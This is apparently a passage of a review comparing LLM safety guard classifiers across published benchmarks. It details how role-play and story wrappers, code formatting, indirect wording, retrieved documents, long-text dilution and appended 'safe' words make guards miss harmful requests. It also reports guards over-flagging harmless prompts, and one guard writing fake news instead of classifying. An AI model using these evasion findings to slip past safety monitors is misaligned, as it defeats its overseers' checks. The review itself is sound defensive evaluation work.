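Young also concludes that smaller guards may generalise better, because the smaller model had higher accuracy in two model families. In Llama Guard 3, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 59.9% and the 8-billion-parameter version 48.4%. Most of that advantage comes from flagging more prompts overall, which raises accuracy when 65% of the test prompts are harmful. The smaller model flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmless ones, compared with 22% and 3% for the larger. Their discrimination is nearly equal, at 0.22 for the smaller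 model and 0.19 for the larger.

The smaller version of ShieldGemma still leads the larger one, with a discrimination of 0.39 against 0.28. However, that result may depend on the instruction template, the operator's text telling a guard what to judge and how to reply. Young ran five of the guards with seven templates each, six written for particular guard families and one generic. The smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across templates, a spread of 20.7 points. Its lead over the larger version in the main test was only 7.7 points, and the template test did not include the larger version.

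Accuracy varied less across templates for the other four guards, by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard, 1.2 for Granite Guardian 3.3, 3.3 for the smaller Llama Guard 3 and 6.8 for Nemotron. Young takes Qwen3Guard's consistency as a sign of "true semantic understanding", but the templates change only the operator's instructions. Qwen3Guard lost more than half its recall when the users' prompts changed.

Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. When one user asked for a sample of fake news for a journalism class, Granite Guardian wrote an article claiming that coffee makes people immortal. Young argues that this happens because developers build these guards from general-purpose chat models, and some prompts bring back the original behaviour.

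Young warns that this could turn a guard into a source of harmful content, but users would see that content only if the product displayed the guard's output. A more likely problem is that the software finds no verdict in the output and has to apply a default. Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 50% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which leaves about 38% with no readable verdict. The guard stops about 88% of harmful prompts if the operator blocks those without a verdict, but only 50% if the operator lets them through.

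The test set-up may have contributed to these failures. Waibl and colleagues ran the same version of Nemotron in its native input format and got a verdict on all 1,400 of their prompts. Those prompts had no framing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the input format or the framing caused the failures.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data contains the test prompts or close copies of them. Young says contamination may explain Qwen3Guard's high public score, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it and that unfamiliar prompt styles could have the same effect.

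Karne's results make memorised prompts a less likely explanation. Qwen3Guard's recall fell almost as far in Karne's tests when the wording became indirect, even though nearly half of the blunt requests were new rewrites that it could not have seen in training. Contamination could still have helped the model somewhat, because the underlying requests came from public test sets.

A guard can also gain an advantage if its training and test data come from the same project, even if it hasn't seen any of the test prompts. GLiGuard's developers trained it on WildGuard's training set. Zaratiana and colleagues report that it had an F1 score of 87.5% on WildGuard's test set and 69.0% on a set from OpenAI, while Llama Guard 4 scored about 73% on both. Familiar data probably accounts for some of GLiGuard's advantage on WildGuard's test set, but Qwen3Guard had a similar gap between its scores, so the two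 sets may also differ in what they count as harmful.

In Waibl and colleagues' own benchmark, a small general-purpose model from Mistral scored 97%, well ahead of the others. Some of the prompts were written by another Mistral model, and the researchers suspected that the small model had an advantage because it was detecting statistical traces of that model's writing. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

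### Known jailbreaks and plain requests

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared guards on plain harmful requests and on the same kinds of request inside jailbreaks. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 330 plain harmful requests and 4,165 harmful jailbreak prompts. Of the jailbreaks, 3,557 use narrative templates such as role-play and nested stories, 548 use simple text transformations such as encodings, and 60 come from a model that refines its attacks automatically.

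The tests, run in early 2025, covered five specialised products and several general-purpose models that were told only to label each prompt harmful or benign. The table includes GPT-4, the general-purpose model with the best overall score. NeMo is only partly a specialised product, because it works by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 an elaborate prompt.

| System | Jailbreaks flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged |
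|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 80% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 55% | 5% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 55% | 24% | 6% |
| Lakera Guard | 78% | 67% | 10% |
| NeMo | 80% | 86% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |

The headings of the first two columns appear to be swapped in the original paper. Its breakdown by type of harm puts LLM Guard at 0% to 3% on plain requests, so the 80% must be the rate for jailbreaks.

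LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught many known jailbreaks but almost none of the plain requests. They reacted to the form of the jailbreak, and only to familiar forms, since LLM Guard's detection rate fell to 0% on some simple encodings. The accompanying blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some products also flagged harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, including one for a hot chocolate recipe.

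LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were designed to detect attacks, not to judge plain requests, so testing them on such requests is open to objection. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a deployed filter has to deal with every kind of misuse. That is fair for a product that relies on one filter, but not for one that pairs an attack detector with a content guard. Llama Guard 4 is a content guard, so its result is harder to dismiss. It has 12 billion parameters, slightly more than a small guard, and caught 63% of plain harmful requests on average, ranging from 43% to 87% by type of harm.

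The overall BELLS score doesn't fully reflect the tools' failures. Detecting jailbreaks and detecting plain harmful requests each count for a quarter of the score, and avoiding false positives on plain harmless prompts counts for half. A tool that never flagged anything would score 0.50, and LLM Guard scored 0.70 while missing nearly every plain harmful request. Flagging the hot chocolate recipe doesn't lower the score, because harmless prompts in jailbreak templates are left out. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage, since it helped label the data.

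The "bitter lesson" of the title is that detecting misuse takes general capability rather than specialised training. The newer benchmark by Waibl and colleagues supports this only in part. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests, with no false positives among 300 harmless prompts, and its 0.6-billion version caught 92.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 89.5%. ShieldGemma's 2-billion version caught 18.3%, so specialised guards varied widely even on the easiest kind of prompt. On jailbreaks, general-purpose models still offered a better balance of detection and false positives.

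### Fourteen guards on mostly toxic text

The May 2026 comparison of 14 guards by Harsh and colleagues is much larger, with 79,331 samples. But it mostly tests how guards react to offensive language, because 85% of the samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores. Only 257 samples are harmful requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

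Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard comes first with 84%, Llama Guard 4 is twelfth with 33%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard is thirteenth with 25%. They found no meaningful correlation between a guard's size and its recall (r = 0.21, p = 0.48).

Ranking by recall favours guards that flag a lot. Qwen3Guard also flagged about 46% of the samples labelled safe, so its discrimination is only 0.38, which ranks seventh. Nemotron has the highest, at 0.46. PoliteGuard, a small classifier that Intel trained to detect impolite text, had a recall of 59% but a discrimination of only 0.05.

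The safe labels are also questionable. All the safe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, where text counts as safe if its highest toxicity score is 0.5 or below. About 79% of these samples score above 0.3, so many are moderately toxic. Since the larger Qwen3Guard had no false positives on Waibl and colleagues' unambiguous prompts, much of the 46% probably comes from borderline text. The toxicity score also averages a passage with its continuation, but the guards received only the prompts, so some labels may depend on the missing text.

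Llama Guard 4's high miss rate on "implicit" harms may have more to do with its policy than with framing. It missed 83.0% of samples in these categories and 18.9% in "explicit" ones, which Harsh and colleagues take as a sign that it matches keywords. The 18.9% equals the average for violence and self-harm, and the 83.0% is close to the average for harassment, profanity and threats. Profanity is the easiest of these to detect with a word list, so a guard that relied on keywords should have done well on it. A simpler explanation is that Llama Guard's policy doesn't cover swearing. A table in *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the guard vendor White Circle, lists profanity as missing from Llama Guard's categories.

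Results on the 257 actual requests support that explanation. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of those from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, compared with 22% of the toxic samples from RealToxicityPrompts. Llama Guard 4's low overall recall is a poor measure of how it handles harmful requests, especially framed ones.

### Errors in the guard and errors in the labels

Zaratiana and colleagues read a selection of GLiGuard's mistakes on five benchmarks. Besides the misses on indirect and fictional prompts, they found false alarms caused by single words. GLiGuard flagged a comment about wanting to "punish" bad people and a remark about charging readers for a newsletter. It also flagged a request for marketing help that opened with a phrase common in jailbreaks. They suggest that a long, detailed story dilutes the signs of harm in a prompt. That would fit the misses on fiction, but they didn't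 test it by varying story length.

They also concluded that many of the apparent errors were faults in the labels. One benchmark labels "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe, probably because the annotators had read the whole conversation it came from. A request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*, is also labelled harmful. Some harmful requests were labelled safe, including one to find a hit man. The review doesn't include a count of the wrong labels.

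*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces another small guard, reports that its developers judged 77% of the guard's apparent misses to be labelling mistakes, compared with only 3% of its false alarms. They say benchmarks often mark harmless content, such as paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggeration, as harmful. If they are right, published miss rates for good guards may be several times too high.

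A weakness of both reviews is that developers decided whether their own model or the benchmark was right. Zaratiana and colleagues thought a notable share of GLiGuard's false alarms were justified, while HaloGuard's developers accepted nearly all of theirs as real errors. Independent reviewers who didn't know the guard's verdict would give more reliable figures.

Label errors matter most for strong guards, because those guards make few real errors. Eight guards together caught only one of Young's 28 business prompts, and label errors could explain that result only if nearly all of those prompts were harmless. Labels are still likely to be less reliable for framed prompts than for plain ones, because people disagree more about whether a request is acceptable when it has a professional purpose or a fictional setting.

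### How well rankings carry over

Four guards appear in the same version in three of these benchmarks, and Qwen3Guard appears in two sizes. The table shows their discrimination on each benchmark. The figures for Harsh and colleagues are calculated from their AUROC values. For yes-or-no verdicts, discrimination equals twice the AUROC minus one.

| Guard | Waibl and colleagues, plain requests | Young, all prompts | Harsh and colleagues, mostly toxic text |
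|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B, 8B, 4B) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard beat ShieldGemma in all three comparisons, so benchmarks can show large, consistent differences, but they are less useful for choosing between good guards. Nemotron, for example, is fourth on plain requests, last on Young's prompts and first on toxic text. An operator whose users mostly write as professionals would learn little from a ranking based on plain requests or toxic text.

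Benchmarks are also good at revealing failures that a narrow experiment would miss, such as guards that answer prompts or detectors that ignore plain requests. They are much worse at showing which feature of a prompt caused a miss. For example, Waibl and colleagues grouped test prompts using role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and two other techniques together because generating them was expensive, so a low score on that group wouldn't show which technique was responsible.

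Young's comparison has the same limitation. To illustrate the gap between public and new prompts, Young contrasts a plain request for malicious software with one from someone who claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to a vendor database. The second prompt adds a persona, but it also asks for something different and milder, in less direct language. If a guard flags the first and passes the second, any of these differences could be the reason. Isolating the effect of the persona would require testing the same request with and without it, plus a matched control.

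## Tests that put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper

A complete test of a wrapper uses both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the wrapper. The wrapped harmless requests are the matched controls. Without them, a guard that flags every role-play prompt would look perfect. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a flag rate "a rate with no denominator" when it lacks this control.

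Guard developers have put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrappers since at least 2024. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) built its dataset by applying jailbreak tactics from real conversations to both harmful and harmless prompts. The same design can be used to test the models that guards protect. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and puts both in identical role-play wrappers.

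### Role-play wrappers

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the design to 13 small guards and two set-ups of the general-purpose model Mistral 7B in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They used 100 very unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones. Without a wrapper, no model flagged more than 3% of the harmless requests, and all but the two ShieldGemma guards missed at most 14% of the harmful ones.

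Bassani and Sanchez then put both sets of requests into nested stories, programming tasks and role-play templates from online forums. They also tested ciphers, which disguise the text, and adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm optimises to change a model's output. These are different problems from framing because they don't give the request a new context.

The table shows how six of the guards did on 84 role-play templates.

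| Guard | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 5% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 22% | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 30% | 2% | 0.68 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0% | 85% | 0.15 |
| MD-Judge 7B | 0% | 89% | 0.11 |

MD-Judge, an academic guard built on Mistral 7B, flagged every harmful request in every template, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests. The larger Llama Guard 3 missed one in ten harmful requests but was far better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

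Some templates may be harmful in themselves, or openly tell the model to drop its rules, so a guard could be right to flag them whatever request they contain. Bassani and Sanchez consider this possibility but couldn't distinguish it from overfitting to known jailbreaks, because developers publish little about their training data. If an operator wants to block every jailbreak attempt, many of MD-Judge's flags on harmless requests are correct. But the operator can still learn almost nothing from those flags about whether the user wanted something harmful.

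The larger Llama Guard 3 missed 10% of harmful requests on average across the 84 templates, but each of the 100 harmful requests got past it in at least one template. The average therefore greatly understates the risk from someone who can try many templates.

### A story wrapper in two wordings

Bassani and Sanchez tested the nested-story wrapper in five settings. They later reworded the wrapper while keeping its logic, but ran the new wording only on the harmful requests. The table gives the results for the science-fiction setting.

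| Guard | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Discrimination | Harmful missed, reworded wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 93% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 0.97 | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 9% | 0.76 | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58% | 0% | 0.42 | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 22% | 0% | 0.78 | 86% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 70% | 0% | 0.30 | 84% |

Granite Guardian 3 2B missed 1% of the harmful unwrapped requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones, so its discrimination was 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96. In the original science-fiction wrapper, it flagged every harmful request but also all 100 harmless ones. Its discrimination therefore fell to 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, even though its miss rate improved slightly, from 1% to 0%.

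When the wrapper's wording changed, the same guard missed 93% of the harmful requests. If the guard's flags had depended on the request inside the story, it should have caught most of the harmful requests in either wording. The original wording most likely triggered the flag by itself. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the guard's training data included this wrapper or similar ones.

The reworded test had no harmless control, so discrimination can't be calculated from it. Discrimination can't be higher than recall, so for Granite Guardian 3 2B it was at most 0.07 in the new wording. The 8-billion-parameter version missed only 27% of the harmful requests. Its discrimination would be 0.73 if it flagged no harmless requests, but below zero if it flagged nearly all of them, as it did in the original wording.

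Bassani and Sanchez have the same suspicion about the training data of ShieldGemma, whose miss rate also rose sharply, but the evidence is weaker. ShieldGemma flagged no harmless requests in the original wrapper, so the wrapper's wording alone was not enough to trigger it. The new wording may simply have been harder for it, as it was for 14 of the 15 models. The exception, Llama Guard 2, had already missed 90% of harmful requests in the original wrapper.

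Changing the story's setting could matter as much as rewording it. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B caught nearly all the harmful requests in every setting, but it also flagged 1% of harmless requests in the science-fiction setting, 41% in the documentary and at least 99% in the other three. Its discrimination therefore ranged from 0.97 in science fiction to about zero in those three settings. A researcher who tested only one setting could have concluded that the model separates harmful from harmless requests well or hardly at all, depending on the setting chosen.

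In the Llama Guard 3 family, the larger model missed far fewer harmful requests in the story wrapper. In the science-fiction setting, the 1-billion-parameter version missed 58% and the 8-billion version missed 15%. Averaged over all five settings, they missed 39% and 8%. With 100 requests per test, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between these two models is too large for that. But the two versions were nearly equal at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in role-play templates, and the larger ShieldGemma missed slightly more than the smaller one in the science-fiction setting.

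Indirect wording can hide a harmful request better than a story does. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the 100 harmful requests by hand in indirect language, with no wrapper. The larger Llama Guard 3 missed 32% of them, about twice as many as it missed in the science-fiction wrapper. This agrees with Karne's finding that making requests less explicit is enough to cause many misses, though Bassani and Sanchez did not test harmless requests rewritten the same way.

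### Code wrappers

The code wrapper came in eight versions, four that present the task as code and four that present it as text. In one code version, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every request, harmful or harmless. In the matching text version, it missed 83% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its discrimination was 0 in the code version and 0.17 in the text version, so an operator would learn little from either about whether a request was harmful. Discrimination did not exceed 0.27 in any of the eight versions.

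Mistral 7B, used as a moderator, showed the same pattern more strongly. It flagged every prompt in all four code versions and missed at least 91% of the harmful requests in all four text versions. With a different moderation instruction, it missed at least 99% of the harmful requests in the code versions too.

These tests don't isolate the effect of format, because the wrapper also scrambles the request. A guard has to reconstruct the request before judging it, so it may miss a harmful one because it couldn't read the text. Some guards flagged every prompt, including the harmless controls. If they couldn't read the requests, they were reacting to the prompts' unusual appearance.

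Granite Guardian 3 2B seems to react to unusual text in general. When Bassani and Sanchez put one typo in each keyword of the harmless requests, the model flagged between 40% and 62% of them, compared with 3% of the originals. Users often make typos, so this would be a serious fault in a product. The same behavior would have looked like robustness in a test that used only harmful requests.

### How closely the harmless requests should match

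The harmless requests can match the harmful ones in wrapper, topic or both. If they differ in topic, a guard can separate the two groups by topic without recognising what makes a request harmful. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. This control was much harder, and WildGuard flagged 45% of the harmless requests even without a wrapper.

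Zhang and colleagues mainly studied encoded text, but they added a control that is useful for any wrapper. An encoded prompt usually comes with an instruction announcing the encoding, so a guard could be reacting to the encoding or to the instruction. To separate the two, they put readable requests inside the same instruction. In one case WildGuard flagged 25% of the encoded harmful requests, which suggests it had some ability to detect them. But it also flagged 44% of readable harmless requests in the same wrapper, about the same rate as without the wrapper.

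In the six cases that Zhang and colleagues report in full, the wrapper itself had little effect on either WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, and in five the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Surrounding text therefore doesn't always change a guard's verdict. But these wrappers were instructions about how to read some text, a much lighter framing than a persona or a story.

A test on image-and-text prompts shows how much the choice of harmless examples can affect a detector's apparent quality. *SelfGuard* (2026) compares its detector, also called SelfGuard, with others on harmful requests that appear as text inside an image. The researchers varied the fonts, sizes and colours and covered part of the text. They used two sets of harmless examples. The first contained ordinary pictures with questions, and the second contained harmless requests that they had turned into images in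 the same style as the harmful ones.

| Detector | AUROC, ordinary pictures | AUROC, same text style |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect 7B | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| HiddenDetect 13B | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| JailDAM | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| SelfGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two of the detectors were only slightly better than guessing once the styles matched. HiddenDetect 7B usually gave the harmless images higher harm scores than the harmful ones, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem.

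Style may not account for the whole drop, because the harmless content also changed. The second set came from XSTest, which collects harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In the SelfGuard team's tests, HiddenDetect 13B flagged 54% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 9% of harmless role-play prompts, while SelfGuard flagged 18% and 7%. To separate the effects of style and wording, the researchers would have had to test the XSTest prompts without the image style too.

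### Harmless documents in the guard's input

Unusual context can also reach a guard when nobody is trying to evade it. Many products search documents for passages related to the user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the product sends the whole prompt to the guard, the guard's input includes these passages as well as the question.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a guard's verdict on a harmful question changes when five related Wikipedia passages are added. The 6,795 questions came from seven test sets. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two general-purpose gpt-oss models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters. On average, adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, with a range of 3% to 24% depending on the guard.

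On average, 72% of the verdict changes were from correct to wrong, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was affected most. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and 90% of those changes were for the worse, which implies that its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

The documents pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether the question was harmful or not. When She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, from "safe" to "unsafe". The 72% figure alone could not show that documents make guards more lenient, because if a guard is right about most harmful questions, even random changes will mostly turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

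These averages imply that the documents lowered the false-positive rate by roughly 5 points and recall by about 7. Much of the effect therefore looks like a shift in the guard's threshold, with a smaller loss of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But the harmless questions came from test sets designed to provoke false alarms, so there were many false alarms to remove. On ordinary traffic, where a guard rarely flags a harmless message, the operator would lose recall without avoiding many false alarms.

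A single document changed many verdicts, and adding more documents changed few others. The researchers take this as a sign that length isn't the main cause. For two guards, however, the direction of the changes depended on the number of documents. With one document, about half of Llama Guard 3's and Llama Guard 4's changes were for the worse, which made the guards less consistent. With ten, the shares were 75% and 95%, respectively, and the guards became more likely to miss harm.

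Related documents were not clearly worse than random ones, which changed fewer verdicts for Llama Guard 3 and the gpt-oss models but more for Llama Guard 4. Changing the search method reduced the number of changed verdicts for every guard but did not eliminate them. The documents also changed 5% to 15% of output guards' verdicts.

She and colleagues tried two simple remedies. More reasoning by the larger gpt-oss model reduced the changes by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the changes for three of the five input guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. An operator can avoid the problem for input checks by giving the guard only the user's question, but the documents then go unchecked, which is a risk if one contains a prompt injection.

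### Harmful passages in long texts

In a longer document, the harmful part can be a tiny share of what the guard reads. Zaratiana and colleagues suggested, based on GLiGuard's errors, that long stories dilute the signs of harm. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested dilution directly, though with encyclopaedia text instead of fiction.

One study tested 13 guards, two of them in both a strict and a lenient setting, on short harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks. It placed each passage at the start, in the middle or at the end of neutral Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Between the shortest and longest texts, average recall on harmful passages fell by about 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless passages judged correctly fell by only 1.3 points.

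The table shows five of the guards, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Discrimination, 256 words | Discrimination, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88% | 80% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.13 |
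| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, lost little recall up to 4,096 words, while Llama Guard 3 had lost more than half of its recall by that length. At the greatest length, 32,768 words, ShieldGemma classified every text as safe. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% at 256 words to 14% at 4,096 and almost zero at 32,768, partly because Chen and colleagues counted outputs with no readable verdict as errors. These made up about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length.

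Padding a harmful passage with neutral text makes the text longer and reduces the share that is harmful. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also tested texts made only of copies of the harmful passage, so that the whole text was harmful at every length. As length increased, average recall fell from 85% to 68% in these texts and from 76% to 25% in those with neutral padding. Most of the loss with neutral padding therefore comes from dilution, with a smaller part from length itself. The repeated-passage test had no harmless version, so some of its higher recall could come from guards flagging strange, repetitive text.

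Another check supports dilution as the main cause. When Chen and colleagues kept only the harmful passage, average recall across six guards rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept the same amount of random filler, recall fell to 24%, so shortening the input helped only when the harmful passage remained.

Attention is the weighting that determines how much a language model draws on each token. In the six guards, attention on the harmful passage at the point of the verdict also fell, by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest texts. Artificially increasing that attention in the parts of the model that focused most on harmful passages raised recall by at most 6.4 points. This is good evidence that attention plays a part, but removing the filler recovers much more recall.

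Llama Guard 3's large loss seems to conflict with the retrieved-document study by She and colleagues, where it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards. Differences in the tests may explain this. That study used a standard template to combine the question with the documents, whereas Chen and colleagues inserted the passage into running text. Their harmful passages were probably also harder to recognise, since Llama Guard 3 missed a third of them even in the shortest texts.

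Chen and colleagues also replaced the Wikipedia filler with real chatbot conversations, program code or Chinese text, using the same 800 passages each time. The six guards' average recall fell with all three types of filler.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 69% | 27% |
| Code | 84% | 49% |
| Chinese text | 72% | 39% |

Recall was higher in code than in conversation at every length the researchers report. Surrounding code is therefore not enough to hide a harmful passage written in readable language, and may even make it stand out. This makes it more likely that the scrambled requests caused many of the misses in Bassani and Sanchez's code wrappers. Recall was lowest in ordinary conversation, perhaps because a harmful message looks much like the messages around it.

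A guard can counter dilution by checking a long text in pieces and flagging the whole text if any piece is unsafe. Chen and colleagues chose the size of the pieces for each guard according to the text's length, and checked the pieces only if the guard had first judged the whole text safe. On test passages not used to choose the sizes, average F1 rose from 65% to 82%. Llama Guard 3 improved from 50% to 77%, while PolyGuard, which had lost less recall, improved only from 81% to 83%. Reading the text again takes more computing power.

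Checking a text in pieces can also cause many false alarms. A text of 32,768 words contains 64 pieces of 512 words. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, its errors are independent, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole text, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, of harmless texts of that length. The Wikipedia test probably understates the false alarm rate, because Chen and colleagues had removed from the filler every piece that any of a group of guards flagged as unsafe.

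## What guards learn from their training data

Some guards flag harmless requests that contain a typo or use a familiar role-play template, but miss harmful requests inside stories with new wording. Guards learn this behaviour from labelled examples, not from rules written by developers, and several studies have linked particular errors to patterns in those examples.

### How keyword filters and trained classifiers fail

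A keyword filter flags harmless text that contains a listed word and misses harmful text that doesn't. A filter that lists "forge" catches a request to forge a doctor's note, but it also blocks a question about how a blacksmith's forge works and passes a request for a note from a doctor the user never saw. NVIDIA's filter for Cosmos, a family of video-generating models, reduces each word to its root, so one entry would cover "forge", "forged" and "forging", but this fixes neither error. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA uses the filter for explicitly unsafe words and relies on a guard model for prompts with more complex meanings.

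A trained classifier can in principle tell the blacksmith from the forger, because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of words. But it can also learn something close to a word list, spread across its parameters where nobody can read it. It can also respond to features a word list can't express, such as tone, stated purpose, text length, or whether a sentence is a question or a command.

Some tests can't distinguish matching text patterns from understanding a request. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared a pattern-matching filter with the safety training of Google's Gemini and found equivalent refusal behaviour on its set of attacks. The two might still differ on another set. If most attacks in a test contain stock phrases, a pattern filter can score as well as a model that understands the requests.

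### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text harmful. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its errors on labelled examples, and any feature that predicts the label can help reduce them. Suppose 95% of the harmful examples are commands and 95% of the harmless ones are questions. On test prompts from the same source, a classifier that flags every command and nothing else would flag about 95% of the harmful prompts and at most 5% of the harmless ones, for a discrimination of about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. On a test containing only questions, it would flag nothing and its discrimination would be zero.

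In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) expect a model to learn shortcuts when a surface feature carries much more information about the label than the intent does. A surface feature can't carry more information than the intent if the labels are accurate, because the intent then determines the label. But a model can still learn a shortcut if the surface feature predicts the label nearly as well as the intent does and is easier to learn.

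### Words that go with a label

The invented example resembles real data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, note that language models wrote many of the examples used to train guards, and that such examples tend to follow consistent patterns. In WildGuard's training set, harmless prompts are typically questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. To find the words most closely tied to each label, they used local mutual information (LMI):

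LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often word w and label y occur together in the data, p(y|w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have that label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common with the word than without it, and zero if the label is equally common either way.

A hypothetical word with p(w, safe) = 0.03, p(safe|w) = 0.75 and p(safe) = 0.5 has an LMI of 0.03 × ln(1.5), or about 0.012, for the safe label, using natural logarithms. For the harmful label, its LMI is 0.01 × ln(0.5), or about −0.007. A rare word that occurs only in safe examples, with p(w, safe) = 0.0001, has an LMI of 0.0001 × ln(2), or about 0.00007, for the safe label. LMI therefore ranks a common word that appears mostly in safe examples above a rare word that appears only in them. This makes sense when looking for shortcuts,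 because a model can correct few training errors by relying on a rare word.

Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 top-ranked words for each label and ran two tests on WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. In the first, they strung together 1 to 100 harm-associated words at random. The strings have no meaning, so the researchers counted every flag as an error. Both guards generally made more errors as the number of harm-associated words rose, but not when the strings were made of random words.

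Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that adding many such words may change a prompt's meaning or add real evidence of harm. It is also unclear whether a guard should label a string of 100 alarming words as safe.

The second test avoids part of this problem because it starts from 683 prompts that really are harmful. Tasawong and colleagues added up to 100 safe-associated words to the end of each prompt. NemoGuard then missed as many as 135 of them and WildGuard 20. Going by their recall on the same benchmark, NemoGuard would have missed about 40 without the added words and WildGuard about 5. The words therefore lowered NemoGuard's recall by about 14 percentage points and WildGuard's by only about 2.

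### Evidence that words are only part of the verdict

Tasawong and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of six test sets with WildGuard's training data, and the table shows three of those sets. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains many harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. In each pair of percentages, the first is the average share of safe-associated words and the second is the average share of harm-associated words.

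| Prompts | Words in harmless prompts | Words in harmful prompts | WildGuard's recall | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training set | 33%, 17% | 10%, 34% | – | – |
| OR-Bench | 15%, 30% | 18%, 28% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 4%, 31% | 3%, 34% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| XSTest | 29%, 13% | 36%, 14% | 91.5% | 98.4% |

The harmless prompts in OR-Bench are closer in vocabulary to WildGuard's harmful training examples than to its harmless ones, and WildGuard wrongly flagged many of them. The harmless prompts in XSTest resemble its harmless training examples, and WildGuard flagged very few. Tasawong and colleagues see this as evidence that WildGuard relies on keywords.

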